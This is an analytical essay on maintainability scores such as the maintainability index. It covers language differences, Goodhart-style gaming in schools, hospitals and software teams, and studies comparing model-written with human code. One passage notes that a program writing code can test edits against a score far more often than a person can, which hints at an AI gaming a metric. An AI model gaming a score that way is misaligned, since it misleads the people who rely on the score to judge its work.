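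The obvious fix is to give each language its own thresholds. Heitlager and colleagues did this for size in the model they built at the Software Improvement Group (SIG), a Dutch consultancy. They converted lines of code into person-years using a published table that estimates, for each language, how many lines a given amount of functionality takes and how much functionality a programmer delivers in a month. A system earns the top rating for size if it represents less than eight person-years of work, which is 66,000 lines of Java, 131,000 lines of COBOL or 46,000 lines of PL/SQL, a database language. For a system in several languages, they convert each part to person-years and add the results.

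This method corrects for much of the difference in wordiness between languages, but only on average. A team that writes unusually terse COBOL gets a better size rating than it would for the same system in typical COBOL. Heitlager and colleagues admit that the method is not very accurate but say it was accurate enough for their consulting work.

The rest of the SIG model uses the same thresholds for every language. A unit of code with a cyclomatic complexity above 50 counts as "untestable". In Java a unit is a single method, but in COBOL it is a whole program, because COBOL has no smaller part that people can run and test separately. A well-organised COBOL program could exceed 50 just because it does many things. The model also counts code as duplicated when a block of at least six lines appears more than once, and six lines of a terse language usually do more than six lines of a wordy one.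 Heitlager and colleagues present these shared thresholds as an advantage, because auditors can apply them to any language and explain them easily. That may be enough when an auditor reads the code afterwards, but an automatic ranking would not correct for the differences between languages.

Ponsard and colleagues recommend using only similar rules that exist in every language being compared. Their auditors leave out measures of object-oriented design when one of the systems is in an older language such as COBOL. They report that this worked for languages ranging from old business languages to current mainstream ones. However, the score then no longer covers faults specific to one language. An auditor comparing C with Python this way would drop the rules about memory, which are among the most useful for C.

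A tool can avoid thresholds by using percentiles, which for a C function that scores 60 means reporting the share of other C functions that score lower. That share depends on which functions are in the comparison, so a developer who may choose them can choose the result. If the scores follow a bell curve, a C function that scores 60 scores higher than about 75% of the human-written functions that Improta and colleagues collected, about 60% of the gpt-oss versions and only 18% of the DeepSeek-Coder versions.

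The population of code used for comparison also changes over time. *code_transformed* reports that the maintainability scores of Python code on GitHub have risen since early 2023, especially in repositories outside computer science. New code will therefore look better against reference code from 2020 than against current code. If a company updates the reference every year, a team's percentile may fall even though its code has not changed.

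Percentiles and separate thresholds remove real differences between languages along with false ones. Suppose programs in one language take twice as long to change as equivalent programs in another. After the adjustment, the average program in each language gets the same score, so the scores don't show this difference to a company choosing a language for a new system. Knowing how much of a gap to remove would require measuring maintenance work directly in both languages.

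### Comparing the same task in two languages

Scores in two languages are easier to compare when the same people or models solve the same task in both. If the tasks are identical, a gap in scores can't be due to kernels being harder to write than web scripts. The 200 shared problems in *code_transformed* come close to this design, and they helped separate the effect of harder problems from the effect of counting.

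But using identical tasks does not correct for inconsistent tools, as the tenfold difference in volume shows. A fair comparison also requires solutions that work. In *code_transformed*, six models each wrote C++ solutions to three problems from the descriptions alone. By my count of the reported results, only 7 of the 18 solutions passed.

An incorrect program can be short and tidy, so a fair comparison should include only tasks solved correctly in both languages. Even then, a Python programmer may call a library function where a C programmer writes forty lines, and the score leaves out the code inside the library. Contest problems also favour short programs that nobody will maintain, so results from them may not hold for a business system maintained for twenty years.

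### The dispute over languages and defects on GitHub

Researchers who cannot set identical tasks usually compare existing projects and adjust statistically for their differences. The best-known attempt, *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* (Ray, Posnett, Filkov and Devanbu, 2014), concerned defects rather than maintainability scores but ran into most of the same problems. It covered 729 projects in 17 languages, with about 1.5 million commits (recorded changes to the code). Ray and colleagues searched commit messages for words such as "bug" and "fix", and used regression to test whether some languages had more bug-fixing commits than others after allowing for factors such as project size and age. Eleven languages differed significantly from the average. They called the effects modest and warned that other factors, such as the kind of person who prefers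 a language, might explain them.

In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019), Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues reanalysed the original study's data and could confirm only four of the eleven associations. The original study had misidentified the language of some files. It identified TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, by the file ending ".ts", but translation files, which hold the text of a program's menus in other languages, can have the same ending. As a result, the main Bitcoin program, which is written in C++, appeared among the TypeScript projects. Translation files rarely need bug fixes, which may partly explain why TypeScript came out as one of the languages with fewer defects.

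The measure of defects was unreliable too. When Berger and colleagues had developers read a sample of the commits, just over a third of those labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes. These errors would matter less if they were equally common in every language, but developers in different communities may describe their work differently, and a community that writes "fix" more often for the same work would seem to produce worse code.

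Ray and colleagues replied that the reanalysis had largely reproduced their results, and that both teams agreed the effects were small and might not exist. The two sides are close on the size of the effects but disagree about whether the original associations can be trusted. The misclassified files support Berger and colleagues on that question, because no regression can adjust for a C++ project recorded as TypeScript.

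Maintainability scores are open to the same errors, and they can also be gamed. The developers in the GitHub study did not know that anyone would count their commit messages, so they had no reason to avoid the word "fix". A team that knows its languages will be compared by MI can choose the language, the mix of languages and sometimes the tool before anyone starts to measure. Comparing each language with its own earlier scores, using the same version of the same tool, removes those choices, but the team can still make any edit that raises a score within one language.

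## How people game measures in other fields and in software

A team that can easily raise its score may not do so. There is little research on when software teams game their metrics, but economists and policy researchers have studied gaming in schools, hospitals and ambulance services in detail. Their findings give some idea of when to expect gaming and how much.

### Four ways a measure can fail

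Manheim and Garrabrant call their four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* failure happens whenever someone picks the top scorers on an imperfect measure. Suppose a program's score is its true maintainability plus some random error. The top programs scored well partly because they are good and partly because their errors were favourable, so on average they are less maintainable than their scores suggest. For example, the early correlation between the MI and human assessments was 0.83. If both follow a bell curve, a system whose index is 2 standard deviations above average should have a human rating about 1.7 standard deviations above average. This happens even when nobody cheats, and the top scorer is still the best choice for a buyer who knows nothing else.

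The size of this effect depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is weak when the errors follow a bell curve. If huge errors are more common than equally huge differences in real quality, a higher score can go with a worse result among the top scorers. A program that keeps most of its logic inside text strings has an error of this kind because the MI hardly counts their contents, so a few such programs could fill the top of a ranking.

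*Extremal* failure happens when people push a score outside the range where anyone checked it. Cutting functions from 100 lines to 20 usually helps maintainers, but cutting them to two may not, because a maintainer then has to jump between dozens of functions to follow one calculation. Hillel Wayne's *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* makes this point about function size and cyclomatic complexity, which partly reflect how readable each function is but are poor measures of the whole module's readability. Extreme scores sometimes also have different causes from ordinary ones. An ordinary function is usually short because its job is simple, while a one-line function is often short because the work happens somewhere else.

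In *causal* failure, someone changes the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal, such as by joining lines. A less obvious version can follow a real improvement. Suppose careful developers write shorter functions and clearer names, and a company trains everyone to be careful. The code and the scores both improve. But the remaining differences in score between teams now come mostly from other things, such as the kind of program each team writes, so the score is less useful for comparing teams.

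*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant use the story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Similarly, a developer who gets a bonus for a higher average MI might add trivial functions that nothing calls, leaving the company with more code to maintain. Even without a bonus, a vendor who knows that a buyer will compare products by MI can reformat the code before the sale to improve its score.

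Gaming usually involves causal or adversarial failure. Regressional failure happens even when nobody tries to raise the score, and a developer who sincerely takes a good rule too far can cause extremal failure.

### Why effort moves to what the employer measures

Economists have a standard argument for why rewarding a measure can harm work that the measure leaves out. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even though bonuses should make people work harder. The usual explanation was risk, since bonuses make pay depend partly on luck and most employees dislike that. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that most jobs consist of several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, a reason that applies even when luck plays no part.

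Suppose a developer has ten hours a week to maintain old code. The company wants five hours spent splitting long functions, which raises the MI, and five on work the MI doesn't count, such as choosing better names and documenting why a strange-looking rule exists. On a fixed wage, the developer earns the same however they divide the hours, so they have no financial reason to ignore the request.

The company then offers $20 for each point of MI, and an hour of splitting functions adds about one point, so an hour spent on names costs the developer about $20 in lost bonus. The developer will still spend some time on names if professional pride, or the prospect of having to read the code later, is worth more than that. A larger bonus shifts more hours to splitting functions. If the developer finds the two tasks equally tiring and doesn't care which gets done, even a tiny bonus shifts all ten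 hours.

Measuring function length more accurately won't fix this, because the lost work is in the names and notes. The company could pay for those too, but it has no good way to count them. It could also reduce the bonus, and in some cases the best bonus is zero, which would explain many fixed wages. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) concludes more broadly from the model that significant distortion remains whether an employer uses a few good measures or many poor ones.

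In this argument, the code may be harder to maintain than it was under the fixed wage even though the developer did useful work and reported it truthfully.

The argument depends on the tasks competing for the same time. If a developer has to understand a function to split it, and thinks of better names while doing so, then a reward for splitting improves the naming too. We would need measurements to tell which effect is larger.

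### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators who had tampered with tests in Chicago's public schools. They had every pupil's answer to every question on the yearly multiple-choice reading and maths tests for grades 3 to 8 from 1993 to 2000.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. The first is a class whose scores jump one year and then rise very little, or fall, the next, since altering an answer sheet teaches the pupil nothing. The second is an unlikely pattern of answers, such as half of a weak class giving identical correct answers to the five hardest questions. The two signs are largely unrelated in honest classes, so Jacob and Levitt counted how many more classes showed both than they would expect by chance.

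They estimate that 3.4% to 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one test each year, depending on the cutoffs. The real figure is probably higher, because when they altered answers themselves to test the method, it missed more than 40% of the cases in which they had corrected six answers for half the class.

In 2002 the school system let them retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the regular test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows how far reading scores had risen since the previous spring, in points on the test's scale. The figures for the random classes combine reading and maths.

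| Classes | Gain on the regular test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected of cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the regular test, teachers suspected of cheating looked better than teachers whose pupils had learned a lot. The retest reversed the order. It worked as a held-out measure because the teachers could not influence it.

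Cheating rose when low scores began to have consequences for schools and pupils. Until 1996, parents and teachers mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. The city then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and holding back pupils in some grades who scored too low. In classes whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the cheating rate by 0.43 percentage points and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1% per test. Classes equally far above average, which had little to fear, showed no significant change. The city had also threatened to replace the staff of failing schools, and cheating rose even though it did not do so at any elementary school in this period.

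Teachers also cheated more when it was easier. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that mixed several grades, where the teacher had to handle different tests with different answers. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' test were about 50% more likely to cheat than those who did not.

Jacob and Levitt left out a milder practice that seems to have been quite common, in which teachers filled in the questions that pupils had left blank. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so this could only help, and a teacher could explain it by saying that the class had learned to put C for every question it didn't reach. Most edits that raise the MI are more like filling in blanks than changing wrong answers, because they break no rule and the developer can give an innocent reason for each. If the comparison holds, a count of outright cheats would miss most of the gaming of code scores.

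### Waiting times in England

In 2001 the English Department of Health began rating each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) from zero to three stars. The rating drew on about 50 kinds of target but depended heavily on a few, most of them about waiting. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that 12 hospitals got no stars in the first year and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

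The reported figures improved quickly. Bevan and Hood cite national auditors who found that 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments in 2002, but only 5.3% did in the spring of 2004. In 2004–05, the official share of patients seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time. Some patients may have misjudged the time, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 19-point gap.

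Hospitals had several ways to meet the four-hour target without treating people faster all year round. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when performance was measured. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were sure of seeing them within four hours of coming through the door. Another target required emergency patients to have a bed within 12 hours of admission, and some hospitals moved trolleys into hallways and classed them as beds.

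Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some of their times, and the records could show a spike in arrivals just inside the limit. Services could also interpret "life-threatening" differently, and the share of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. This choice affects the result in the same way that the choice of tool or mix of languages affects an MI average.

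One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, which is probably an undercount and is the worst harm that Bevan and Hood describe. The multitask argument predicts this kind of damage, and the waiting times for new patients would not have shown it.

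Much of the data came from the trusts that the government was rating, and nobody audited it systematically, so it is hard to say how many trusts gamed the targets. The studies that Bevan and Hood collected found gaming in between 7% and 33% of the organisations they examined.

Bevan and Hamblin compared ambulance services across the UK. All four countries adopted an eight-minute target for urgent calls, but only England published ratings that shamed the services that missed it, and only England met it. Three English services reached the target in 2000–01, and 26 out of 31 did in 2004–05. For less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, only one service reached 75% of calls within eight minutes in each year. Some of the improvement on urgent calls came from altered response times, but altering them would have been pointless without the ratings, so the ratings changed what people did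 whether they responded faster or altered the times.

The four-hour limit also did a lot of good. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated its effects on emergency patients using bunching, a method that compares how many patients leave just before the limit with how many would leave then if the pattern at other times continued. They found that the limit shortened the affected patients' stay by 21 minutes and cut mortality by 14%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* puts the fall in deaths within a year at 0.3 percentage points, from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. This relative fall is much smaller, presumably because the 14% covers a shorter period.

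Doctors under the limit also gave more treatment and admitted more patients to hospital. Admitting someone after three hours and fifty minutes ends the measured wait, which looks like gaming, but some of those admissions may have saved lives. Without the mortality data, nobody could have known whether they were gaming or helped patients. Pressure on a maintainability score could likewise lead teams to improve some code and game the score on the rest.

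Bevan and Hamblin argue that people will take a measure seriously only if someone has a reason to game it. If they are right, a company that wants a score to change behaviour should expect some gaming and plan checks for it alongside the score.

### What researchers know about developers

The evidence from software is weaker than the Chicago retest. No study seems to have measured developers gaming the MI itself. The available evidence is a few studies of traces that developers leave in code, and a larger number of stories from people who have managed or advised software teams.

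The best-measured behaviour is suppressing warnings, which means telling a static analyser not to report them. In *Quieting the Static* (2023), Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis searched 1,425 open-source Java projects that used the analyser FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs. They found 8,298 suppressions in the configuration files of 168 projects and 2,943 in the code of 91 projects, so more than four fifths of the projects had neither.

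Liargkovas and colleagues read about 700 suppressions of analyser warnings together with the surrounding code and found that only a minor share dealt with false alarms, even though false alarms made up between 18% and 86% of all warnings in earlier studies, depending on the tool. A significant number of the suppressions added technical debt, meaning that the developer had left a problem for someone to deal with later.

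This shows that developers silence justified warnings, but not why. They may be protecting a score, trying to keep a report short enough to read, or short of time. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that some suppressions are useless and others can hide warnings by accident. For example, a directive that silences one harmless warning in a function may hide a serious one that appears a year later. Whatever the developer intended, suppressions can improve any score built from rule violations, such as SonarQube's debt ratio, but they don't affect the MI.

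The fullest account of developers changing code just to improve a metric is *Getting What You Measure* (2012). Bouwers, Visser and van Deursen, who all have ties to the Software Improvement Group (SIG), draw on more than 200 one-off investigations and the tracking of more than 400 systems. They call the problem "treating the metric" and say it is the most common of the four pitfalls they describe, though they give no counts.

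Their main example is the number of parameters, the values that a function needs from the code that calls it. A long list can mean that the function does too many things. Here are two ways to call a function that books a hotel room:

```
book(name, email, start, end, room, guests, breakfast, parking)
book(details)
```

The second call passes the same eight values, packed into one container. The count falls from eight to one, but a maintainer has to read the whole function to learn what it needs, and may not notice a misspelt label until the program runs. Bouwers and colleagues prefer to combine only the start and end dates into a single "period", because the two belong together and the program can then check in one place that the start comes first. This improves the code but lowers the count only from eight to seven.

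They have seen some developers make the bad change because they don't understand what the metric is for and are honestly trying to fix the code, and others make it to game the system. The result looks the same, so they suggest listening to how people explain their work. A developer who says that the duplication percentage is too high is probably just trying to improve the number, while one who says that a bug now has to be fixed in four places has understood the goal.

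The evidence on test coverage is weaker. Coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests, and many teams set a minimum. Suppose the program that adds two numbers and caps the result at ten is now a function called `capped_sum`. This test runs every line of it:

```
def test_capped_sum():
    capped_sum(7, 8)
```

A test can run every line of a function without checking what it returns. Coverage is then 100%, but the test would still pass if the function returned the wrong answer. Many programmers will have seen tests like this, though no study seems to have counted how many tests developers write only for coverage. Industrial Logic, a consultancy that warns about coverage targets, says that teams without the means to fix the underlying problem may learn to improve the numbers instead.

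The same goes for splitting functions to get under a limit. Wayne's essay came out of an argument with people who thought small functions were always a good idea, so at least some developers split code because they believe in it, without pressure from a manager. Researchers could measure the practice using the bunching method. If a company capped cyclomatic complexity at 10, an unusually large number of functions at 9 and 10, with very few at 11, would show that developers respond to the cap. The researchers would then have to time later changes to the code to find out whether the splits helped.

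Other stories are closer to predictions. John D. Cook, who has managed a software team, expects that developers judged by their number of comments will write long, unhelpful ones, and that paying people to fix bugs will encourage them to create some. The metric he actually observed, a complexity score that nobody on the team had been trying to lower, worked well. It showed that one function was 100 times as complex as anything else in the team's code, which drew attention to a problem Cook had missed or underestimated.

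### When to expect gaming

Bevan and Hood expect the amount of gaming to depend on motive and opportunity. In the cases from schools and hospitals, people had a motive because the stakes were high. They had the opportunity because they knew the formula, could raise the result easily and faced weak checks, and because the harm appeared late or somewhere else. Maintainability scores offer plenty of opportunity, but the motive varies widely between companies.

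In most companies nobody loses a job over the MI, and developers can ignore a yellow mark in Visual Studio. The stakes are higher when an audit decides which of two products a customer buys, or when a merge gate stops developers from finishing their work. In Chicago the pressure mainly affected classes in danger of failing. A gate would probably have a similar effect, with most of the gaming in files about to fall below the limit. Rankings can add pressure too. *Industrial Code Quality Benchmarks* (2024) proposes to gamify maintainability, which means motivating developers with game-like feedback. The English ratings show how strongly people can respond to a public ranking, although those managers also feared being sacked.

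Anyone can look up the MI's formula, and keeping a formula secret wouldn't help much if developers can run the tool whenever they like. They can make an edit, check the score and keep the edit if the score went up, whereas a teacher in Chicago got only one set of results a year. A program that writes code can test edits this way far more often than a person can.

The effort needed to raise a score also matters, as the mixed-grade classes in Chicago suggest. Joining lines or adding a comment takes seconds, and splitting a function at an arbitrary point takes a few minutes with a good editor. Working out where to split the function and what to call the pieces may take a day. A developer who needs three more points before a deadline has an obvious reason to make the quicker edits. CodeHealth scores are harder to change with a single layout edit, but a one-line directive can turn off the check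 for a code smell.

Gaming is easier to check for in software because most teams keep their code in a version control system, which records every change and who made it. A reviewer can see that a change only joined lines or added a suppression, whereas inspectors of English hospitals had to infer gaming from odd patterns in the data. The record helps only if someone reads it, and Cook considers reviews by people far better than metrics. A company that adopts a score to spend less on reviews gives up the check most likely to catch gaming. Developers can also often edit the analyser's configuration, so they may control the measurement itself, like the teachers who supervised their own pupils.

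The harm from gaming a maintainability score nearly always comes late, because badly split code causes no trouble until someone has to change it. In Chicago, the false gains disappeared within a year, when the pupils took the next test. Code can go unchanged for much longer, and the maintainer who then struggles with it has no reason to suspect that a score was the cause. Developers who expect to maintain their own code have a good reason not to game the score. Contractors who hand over a finished system and leave have much less reason, and the client may well judge them by a score.

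## How AI-generated code scores when nobody asks for a high score

A model that writes one function from a short description gets no reward for a high score, and in most experiments nobody has told it that a score exists. Its code still tends to get a higher MI than human-written code for the same job. The extra points don't reflect more maintainable code, and the largest comparison of human and model code shows where they come from.

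### The same function, written by people and by models

Improta and colleagues paired 787,562 human-written functions from about 34,000 open-source repositories with versions written by three models: DeepSeek-Coder, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and one from OpenAI. The models worked from each function's signature (the line with its name and parameters) and docstring (a short description of what it does). Judging by the paper's example prompts, the researchers asked for the function without mentioning maintainability. Since people and models were given the same tasks, easier tasks can't explain the difference in scores.

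The table shows the average length and MI, on Microsoft's scale. The last column is the gap the MI formula gives when applied to each group's average lines, volume and complexity.

| Language | Human lines | Model lines | Human MI | Model MI | Actual gap | Gap predicted from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 | 6.6 | 60.6 | 68.5 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Java | 14.1 | 7.8 | 59.8 | 66.7 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
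| C | 26.4 | 11.4 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 10.2 | 11.2 |

The prediction was bound to be roughly right because the index has no other inputs. In Python, shorter functions account for 6.3 of the predicted points and lower volume for 2.4. Lower complexity accounts for only 0.2, although the models' functions have far fewer branches.

The predictions are about a point too high because they are calculated from averages. A few very long functions raise the average length a lot but lower the average score only a little, since the formula uses logarithms. Human code has more of these functions. In Python, the standard deviation of function length is 15 lines for human code and about 5 for the models' code.

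Improta and colleagues recognise the problem and treat the models' lead "with caution rather than as a finding".

### What the missing lines may have done

They think the models' functions are shorter mainly because they do less. In their view, the extra human lines hold error handling, checks on parameters, configuration and code for unusual inputs. Suppose the docstring is "Read a price from a file" and the signature has two parameters, a path and a default price. A model might write this:

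```
def read_price(path, default):
    with open(path) as f:
        return float(f.read())
```

A developer who has seen files go missing might write this:

```
def read_price(path, default):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return float(f.read())
    except (OSError, ValueError):
        return default
```

The second version returns the default price if the program can't read the file or the file doesn't contain a number. It is twice as long, so the lines term alone lowers its score by 6.6 points.

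The first version never uses its `default` parameter, and static analysers often found unused parameters in the models' code. In C, they reported 17,435 in the human functions, 22,567 in those by OpenAI's gpt-oss, 52,932 in Qwen's and 87,606 in DeepSeek-Coder's. Each signature came from the human function, so an unused parameter may mean that the model left out something the human version does. This supports the paper's explanation, but only indirectly, because the study did not count lines of error handling.

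ChatGPT's Python functions seem to do better than human ones on one type of security finding, poor checks for unusual conditions. They have only 1,539 of these findings, compared with 13,157 in the human functions, where they make up about half of all security findings. The models may write better checks, or their shorter functions may contain fewer operations that need one.

The short prompts probably matter too, because a docstring of about 25 words rarely lists every failure that a function has to handle. The prompts also left out the rest of the project, which the original developers knew. Some of the short functions may be better than the originals, for example because they call a library function where a developer wrote a loop. Improta and colleagues had no tests for these functions, so they could not tell concise code from incomplete code.

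### Defects and security

The table shows their defect and security findings for the same functions, as the share in which a static analyser reported at least one problem. The percentages are comparable only within a language, because each language has its own analyser rules.

| Language | Author | Lines | MI | With a defect finding | With a security finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Human | 12.8 | 60.6 | 55.5% | 5.6% |
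| | ChatGPT | 6.8 | 68.0 | 38.7% | 8.0% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 5.7 | 69.9 | 61.0% | 8.0% |
| | Qwen | 7.2 | 67.6 | 62.5% | 5.7% |
| Java | Human | 14.1 | 59.8 | 34.3% | 3.0% |
| | ChatGPT | 9.0 | 64.5 | 35.3% | 8.2% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 7.6 | 66.0 | 69.9% | 19.6% |
| | Qwen | 6.8 | 69.5 | 27.2% | 6.1% |
| C | Human | 26.4 | 52.1 | 45.9% | 8.9% |
| | gpt-oss | 14.5 | 57.7 | 42.4% | 9.4% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder | 7.1 | 68.2 | 49.3% | 9.1% |
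| | Qwen | 12.5 | 60.9 | 46.0% | 6.7% |

In every language, ranking the models from highest to lowest MI gives the same order as ranking them from shortest to longest code. This ranking is a poor guide to defects, since the model with the highest MI had the fewest defective functions in Java but the most in C.

Many of these defects are minor. In human-written Python, nearly half of the findings come from one rule against using parts of a class that its author marked as internal, and experienced developers often break that rule on purpose. The most common findings in the models' code are also minor, such as unused parameters and leftover print statements.

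Length also affects these counts, because a longer function has more places for a fault. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), an analysis of model-written programs, found that harder tasks led to more findings, but not always more per 100 lines. Dividing Improta and colleagues' totals by the average lengths gives about 6.5 defects per 100 lines for human Java, 8.1 for both ChatGPT and Qwen, and 14.4 for DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen's Java therefore has fewer defects than human code per function but more per line. Counting per function favours a model that leaves work out, while counting per line penalises a model that does the same work in fewer lines.

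Improta and colleagues also checked whether the MI predicts defects once length is held constant. In human-written Java, the correlation between the MI and the number of defects was −0.51, so functions with better scores tended to have fewer defects. After they adjusted for lines of code, the correlation was −0.01. In DeepSeek-Coder's Python, a higher MI was associated with more defects in how functions and classes are organised, with a correlation of 0.49 after the same adjustment. They attribute this to the model often writing nearly empty classes, which are short enough to score well.

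The security findings depend on the programming language. In Python, the analyser reported 13,419 possible command injections (flaws that let an attacker run commands on the computer) in ChatGPT's functions and 2,243 in the human ones. In Java, DeepSeek-Coder's code had nearly eleven times as many of the most serious findings as human code, and Qwen's had 1.6 times as many.

The order reverses in C, where human code had 13,565 of the most serious findings, compared with 11,491 for DeepSeek-Coder, 6,580 for Qwen and 5,941 for gpt-oss. Most of the findings in human code were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), an earlier version of the study, covered only Python and Java, not C.

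Much of the reversal disappears after adjusting for length. The human C functions had about 1.8 serious findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.5 for gpt-oss, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek-Coder. Code from all three models also had more race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of simultaneous tasks) than the human code. Qwen's total is probably too low, because 16% of its C answers were empty or malformed and the analyser can't detect faults in those.

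### Older models and a newer one

The models in this comparison are old. ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the others are small enough to run on a few graphics processors. Improta and colleagues also limited answers to 512 tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time) and left out code that an analyser couldn't read. These choices may have removed some of the models' longest functions and made the average function look shorter.

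The use of a different OpenAI model, gpt-oss, for C also affects the size of the gap. The researchers had gpt-oss write 1,000 Python and 1,000 Java functions, and these were longer than ChatGPT's. ChatGPT would therefore probably have written shorter C functions and scored higher.

They then tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 of the tasks. Its functions were 98.7% as long as the human ones in Python, 94.9% in Java and 78.7% in C. They don't report its MI, but if its code branched as much as the human code, the formula gives it an unearned lead of only about 0.6 points in Python and 0.8 in Java, but 3.1 in C.

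This may not be entirely due to the newer model. The 600 tasks come from a set Improta and colleagues built from functions where at least two of the older models had three or more findings each. That rule probably favours tasks on which the older models wrote more code than usual, and the paper doesn't give the length of their code on the same 600 tasks.

Claude's code was about as long as the human code and had a similar number of defects (933 compared with 947). But 30.2% of Claude's functions had a security finding, compared with 22.7% of the human ones, and the difference was largest in Python.

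### Other human baselines

Model code isn't always shorter than human code. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compared model code with answers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The models' code averaged 50 lines and the human answers 14. Error handling appeared in 31% of the model samples and 8% of the human ones, the opposite of what Improta and colleagues infer. Someone answering a question online usually shows only the step the asker is missing. If a tool scored each sample as one function, the lines term alone would make the models' score about 12 points lower than the human one.

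In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026), the human solutions were longer than the models' correct solutions but generally had lower cyclomatic complexity. The MI could still give the models' solutions a better score because it gives complexity so little weight.

Contest solutions are a third kind of baseline. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* used SonarQube's estimates of repair time to compare solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4o with Python solutions from programming sites, written by people who mainly needed a correct answer. With no examples in the prompt, the model's solutions to introductory problems needed an average of 3.75 minutes of repair, compared with 7.2 for the human ones. On competition problems the gap was much smaller, 6.1 minutes against 7.0.

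The same solutions look worse when judged by code smells. The paper reports that, on introductory problems, the odds of a code smell were 3.57 times as high for the model as for people. That figure seems to be based on shares of all the smells found, which were 51% for the model and 22% for people. If the model and people contributed equal numbers of solutions, the model's solutions averaged about 2.3 times as many smells.

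The researchers also trained GPT-4o further on 240 of the problems and their solutions. This fine-tuned version produced under 1% of the smells on introductory problems, but that doesn't show that it wrote the cleanest code. They tested it on only 160 problems at each level, out of a dataset of 10,000, so it had far fewer chances to produce a smell.

The fine-tuned model also solved the fewest problems. The researchers ran 15 solutions from each group, and 7 from the fine-tuned model passed, compared with 8 from the ordinary model and all 15 from people. The sample is too small to distinguish the two models, but the gap between the models and people is clear. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) found a similar conflict in several languages. Models could write short, tidy code that did not compile or solve the task, and ranking them by clean code gave a different order from ranking them by problems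 solved.

### Whole projects before and after AI assistance

Developers usually read a model's function before adding it to a project, and they may edit it, reject it or ask for another. The code they keep may therefore differ from what the model first wrote. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 Java and 25 Python projects as they were in 2021, before ChatGPT, with the same projects in 2024 and 2026. By 2026, the projects showed traces of coding agents.

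By SonarQube's measures, the projects had 7.3% fewer code smells per function in 2026 than in 2021, and 11% less estimated repair time per function. Complexity, bugs and security findings did not change significantly. The fall in smells held up in a second statistical test, but the fall in repair time did not. In the median Java project, repair time per function rose from 3.1 to 4.1 minutes.

Smells per function can fall when functions get shorter, even if smells per line stay the same. Functions probably did get shorter in the typical Java project, where the number of functions grew faster than the number of lines. Shorter functions can't explain the result in Python, where lines grew faster than functions.

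Marchezan and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the improvement. Every project in the sample had adopted agents, so the study had no comparison group, and developers may have cleaned up old code for other reasons. Most of the code was also old. The 2021 versions had about a million functions, and the two later versions together added only about 190,000.

They also tested whether projects were filling up with similar code. Similarity fell in Java on two of the three measures and did not change significantly in Python, even though Improta and colleagues had found that model code is more repetitive than human code once names are replaced with placeholders. The fall may be partly artificial because each function was compared with its closest matches from the same period, and the much larger group of 2021 functions offered more chances of a close match.

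None of these comparisons timed anyone changing the code. Gəruslu and colleagues found the same gap in the studies they reviewed, which usually inferred maintainability from smells, estimated repair time and coding standards. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to have agents fix problems that developers had already fixed in real projects, then run SonarQube and CodeScene on both versions. That would be more realistic than testing single functions, but the comparison would still depend on scores.

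### Comparing models by their scores

Among the models in Improta and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-Coder has the highest maintainability index (MI) for Python and C, and Qwen has the highest for Java. In each language, the model with the highest MI also writes the shortest functions. Correcting the MI for length would leave almost nothing to compare, because length explains nearly all of the index.

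Unearned points can also make a better model look worse. Suppose a team replaces one of the older models with one that writes functions as long as a developer's. The team's average MI could fall by several points because the new functions handle missing files and bad input. A manager who saw only the score might switch back to the older model.

The size of a model's lead is also misleading in comparisons across languages. The models outscore people by more in C than in Java, but the human-written C functions were almost twice as long as the Java ones, so the models had more to leave out.

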